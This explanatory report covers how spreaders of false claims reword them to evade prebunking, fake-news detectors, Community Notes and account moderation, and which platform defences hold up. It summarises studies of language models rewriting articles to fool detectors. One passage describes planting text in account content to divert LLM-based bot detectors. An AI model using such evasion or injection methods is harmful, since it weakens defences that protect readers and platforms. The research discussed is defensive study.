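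Prebunking can still work when a claim is reworded, but only if the claim uses a technique that people have learned to spot. A reader who knows that a question can imply an accusation might be wary of "Why won't the council rule out selling the library?" The statement "the council is planning to sell the library" is false but uses no such technique, so a reader would have to know something about the council to recognise it as false. The statement would therefore get past prebunking more easily than the question.

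### Retraining detectors against a rewriter

A developer can also prepare a detector for future revisions by training it on simulated ones. One program rewrites texts to get past the detector, the detector trains on the results, and the cycle repeats. *RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran five such rounds. In each round, a small language model rewrote 500 real news articles to make some of the facts wrong, and the detector trained on these and 500 new real articles. The detector could also look up related stories in a collection of about 811,000 articles. The rewriter received written feedback on what had exposed its earlier attempts.

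The researchers compared this detector with two others trained on the same number of false articles from a rewriter that never adapted. They tested all three on articles by GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model that was not used in training. For each rewriter, the table gives the AUC of this detector and of the better of the two comparison detectors.

| Rewriter used in training | Original test, fixed rewriter | Original test, adapting rewriter | New attacker, fixed rewriter | New attacker, adapting rewriter |
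|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4 | 74.2 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 71.3 | 75.1 | 65.9 | 69.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.9 | 75.6 | 66.5 | 69.6 |

The gains carried over to the new attacker. The retrained detector lost five to six points but kept its lead of roughly three to six points over the others. This is the best evidence that such training teaches a detector more than the habits of one rewriter. However, Ma and colleagues do not describe the new attacker adjusting its articles to the finished detector, which is what an adaptive spreader would do next. With an AUC of about 70, the detector also ranks about three in ten pairs of true and false stories the wrong way round. The results come from one collection of news stories, and the researchers leave repeated runs to future work.

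Access to related articles helped more than retraining, adding 7 to 15 points on the original test and 8 to 9 against the new attacker. However, it added nothing when the articles the software found shared little wording with the story being tested. This is a serious limit for new rumours, which may have no coverage.

The results are weaker in Tian, Ho and Chen (2025), *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*. The detector was a debate between copies of a language model, with another copy as judge, and both the rewriter and the detector revised their own written instructions after each round. The rewriter reduced the F1 of five existing detectors on false items by an average of 53.4% on Chinese social media posts and 34.2% on English celebrity gossip. On the English items, F1 fell by 65% to 69% for language models that simply judged each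 item, but by 4% for a smaller model trained specifically on labelled news.

Retraining recovered little of this. After one round of revision, the debating detector caught 21.7% of the rewritten Chinese items, up from 16.5%, and 53.4% of the English ones, up from 44.9%. Even these gains may be overstated. Accuracy and recall (the share of false items caught) are identical in every row of the results, so the test appears to have contained only false items. A detector that had merely become more suspicious of everything would also have scored higher. The detector also received the core of the rewriter's instructions, which a real defender would rarely have. Tian and colleagues tested it only against that rewriter, so the results don't show how well it would work against new attackers.

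Retraining also needs examples of what attackers are doing now. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, write that detectors of AI-written posts often fail in real use, mainly because there are too few examples whose origin is known. They created their own by having software imitate real users across several languages and platforms. This helps to identify posts written by a machine, but not to tell whether a post is true.

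A detector could instead look for features that a spreader would not want to remove. *FakeSpotter* (2026) describes a tool that scores a text on 19 features associated with manipulation, whatever its topic. Its developers argue that anyone who hid these features would also have to give up much of what helps misleading content spread. If so, the spreader would lose some of their audience with each revision that avoided detection. The developers did not test this argument, and they acknowledge that a sophisticated producer could still write text that evades the tool. Their collection contained only 764 texts.

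The rewriting experiment by Tian and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. In their published example, the rewriter made a gossip story calmer and more formal. People found such stories harder to recognise as false, and their accuracy on the English items fell from 81% to 48%. The study did not measure sharing, so the calmer stories might still have spread less.

Most detector research does not address long campaigns. Wei and colleagues conclude that current defences mainly cover localised attacks that researchers define in advance. They found no defence aimed specifically at false narratives that develop over several rounds, or at campaigns that adapt over time.

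### Arriving before most people have seen the post

A correction does little for people who have already seen the post. Pfeffer and colleagues estimated in 2023 that half of all views of a typical tweet come within about 80 minutes. If the remaining views halved every 80 minutes, about 98% of them would come before the median note in Wack and Warren's sample, which took 7.3 hours. Posts that attract notes probably circulate for longer than a typical tweet, but even if the halving took five hours, 64% would come before the note. The delay starts again each time a spreader publishes a new version, which can happen a few times a day.

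Warning labels work well on people who see them. Glauser describes an experiment led by Cameron Martel with more than 14,000 Americans, half of whom saw labels on false headlines. The labels reduced belief in the headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%. Even among people with little trust in fact-checkers, sharing fell by more than 16%.

Coverage is a bigger problem. Mantzarlis found notes on 3% of debunked Instagram posts and on 20.5% of the X posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked. If notes worked as well as the labels in Martel's experiment, and appeared before anyone saw the posts, they would cut sharing of these posts by about 5% on X and less than 1% on Instagram. Late notes would reduce sharing by less.

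AI writers on X were meant to help with both problems. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X's system works. An AI writer has to pass automatic checks, such as whether its links are valid, before it can take part. It may then write more notes if a higher share of its earlier notes succeed. Human raters still decide which notes appear.

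AI writers now produce about half of the visible notes on X. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X owns the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X's evaluation in June 2026 found that AI notes added to human notes and did not displace them. X was evaluating its own system, but it measured the speed of notes as well as their number and quality.

AI can write notes for twenty variants of a claim in seconds, but people still have to rate them, so the supply of human raters is now the tighter limit. To save raters' attention, Miller and colleagues use software to filter out notes that are unlikely to succeed. According to Mündges, only around 10% of the notes people write on X ever appear, and partisans can in effect veto an accurate note by refusing to rate it helpful.

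Chatbots answer much faster than Community Notes and don't need votes, but they are least reliable on new claims, where speed matters most. Martel, quoted by Glauser, considers AI useful against well-debunked myths but points to glaring failures on breaking news. In a study Glauser cites, Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that had been labelled misleading in notes. Note submissions on X also fell substantially around March 2025, when Grok's reply feature launched, perhaps because users saw it as a substitute.

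### Where the platform programmes stand

As of December 2026, Meta still relies on notes in the United States and on professional fact-checkers elsewhere. In its Latin American test, users can sign up to write notes but the public can't see them, and fact-checking continues. The Straits Times reports that Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and that the company's oversight board has warned notes alone could lead to real-world harm. Mündges points out that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep professional fact-checking in any of the test countries.

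The mixture of systems leaves a gap that spreaders can use without changing the claim. Users in other countries don't see notes written by Americans, and Meta discourages fact-checkers outside the United States from labelling posts by foreign publishers. A false post from an American page can therefore reach readers in Germany with neither a note nor a label.

Community Notes reach some posts that the old programme could not. Meta exempted politicians' own statements from professional fact-checking, but Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, found notes on politicians' posts before the November midterms, the first nationwide American vote since the change. Some of those notes were not fact-checks. Meta told Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, that it now puts notes on twice as many American posts a day as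 it used to label. The notes may cover different posts, since so few of the ones AFP debunked have one.

Professional labels hold up better than notes against a reworded claim because of claim matching. When the claim itself changes, for example from a vote to a plan, both systems have to start again.

### Giving the spreader less to learn from

If revision depends on feedback, platforms and checking services can give less of it. The experiments with automated checkers showed that withholding reasons offers less protection than it seems to. Limiting how many drafts each user can test is more promising. If each draft has a 5% chance of success, as assumed earlier, cutting the number of tries from ten to three lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from about 40% to about 14%.

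A cap on tries, however, works only if new accounts are also limited. Someone who opens five accounts gets fifteen tries, and a 54% chance of getting a version of the claim past the checker. If an account with the checker cost as little as a fake account on X, the extra tries would cost less than fifty cents. A rewriter can also practise on a similar checker that has no cap. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, test their attacks under realistic limits on the number of attempts, because older attack programs assumed far more access than a platform would give.

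A platform can also delay its response, for example by removing a hundred accounts at once at the end of the week, so that their owner can't tell which post led to the removal. The posts stay up in the meantime, though. Some platforms instead publicise their response as it happens. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes how X spent 24 hours in July 2026 posting updates on how AI-generated spam was changing and how the company was responding. These updates reassure users, but spammers can read them too.

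The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give the poster specific reasons for a restriction by the time it takes effect. Platforms may still take their time before imposing the restriction.

These measures would also burden honest users. A cap on checks designed to stop a rewriter would also stop a teacher who wants to check thirty claims for a lesson, although the service could allow more checks on published posts than on unpublished drafts. Vague notices mainly hurt people who made a genuine mistake. Someone who shared the library story in good faith could correct it if the platform explained what was wrong, but if the notice says only that the post "violated our terms", they have to guess what to fix.

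### Acting on accounts and on sharing

Reworded claims often come from the same account, or from the same group of accounts posting in step, so a platform can act against those accounts whatever the wording. *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026) reports the company's claim that it identified 200,000 automated accounts, about 200 of which allegedly focused on posting against AI data centres. If X is right, closing the whole network removed far more posting capacity than any fact-check of the data-centre posts could have.

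The owner can buy replacements, though. At the average price of $0.10 that Cambridge researchers found for an X account, replacing 200 would cost $20 and replacing all 200,000 would cost $20,000. The larger sum is a real expense for a small operator but trivial for a state. Closing accounts therefore works best where new ones are expensive, such as on WhatsApp or in Japan.

People who spread false claims can also disguise their accounts. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) describes attacks on detectors that use a language model to judge whether an account is automated. An attacker can plant text in the account's content that diverts the model from its task. Detectors that mistake real people for bots silence them, and wrongly closing an account is a heavier penalty than wrongly labelling a post.

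A milder measure is to reduce the reach of accounts that repeatedly post false claims. The penalty applies to the account, so rewording a claim doesn't remove it. Someone still has to establish that the earlier claims were false, and notes work less well for this than professional verdicts. Mündges adds that Meta has not presented its notes as a way of penalising repeat offenders.

One defence is to make it harder for people to share messages. In 2020, WhatsApp limited messages that people had already forwarded many times to one chat at a time, and the company said that such forwarding then fell by 70%. The limit applies equally to true and false messages. It depends on how often a particular message has been forwarded, so a revised claim that someone types out as a new message starts from zero.

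A reminder to think about accuracy isn't tied to a particular claim, so revising the claim doesn't get around it. Glauser describes two large field studies by Lin and colleagues, who used advertisements on Facebook and Twitter to encourage people to consider accuracy before sharing. Among Facebook users who had previously shared misinformation, the advertisements reduced further sharing by 2.6%. That study covered 33 million users but followed them for only an hour after the advertisement. The Twitter study followed over 157,000 users for days to weeks and found a reduction of up to 6.3%. Lin thinks more frequent prompts could do better.

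A small reduction can add up if it applies to every step of a chain. If each person who passed on a claim was 2.6% less likely to do so, there would be about 23% fewer shares at the tenth step. This is optimistic because the studies measured the effect only on past sharers and for a limited time. The Facebook figure may also miss some revised claims. The study relied on fact-checkers and Facebook's own systems to identify people who had shared misinformation. If it counted later sharing the same way, it would have missed any variant that escaped both.

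The Digital Services Act allows for such measures. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and lists changes to recommendation systems among the possible steps. Platforms may have commercial reasons to avoid these steps. Glauser describes a study in Nigeria in which videos of celebrities speaking against ethnic hatred made people less likely to share hateful posts, but also seemed to reduce their time on Twitter. Martel thinks companies are currently unwilling to invest heavily in moderation.
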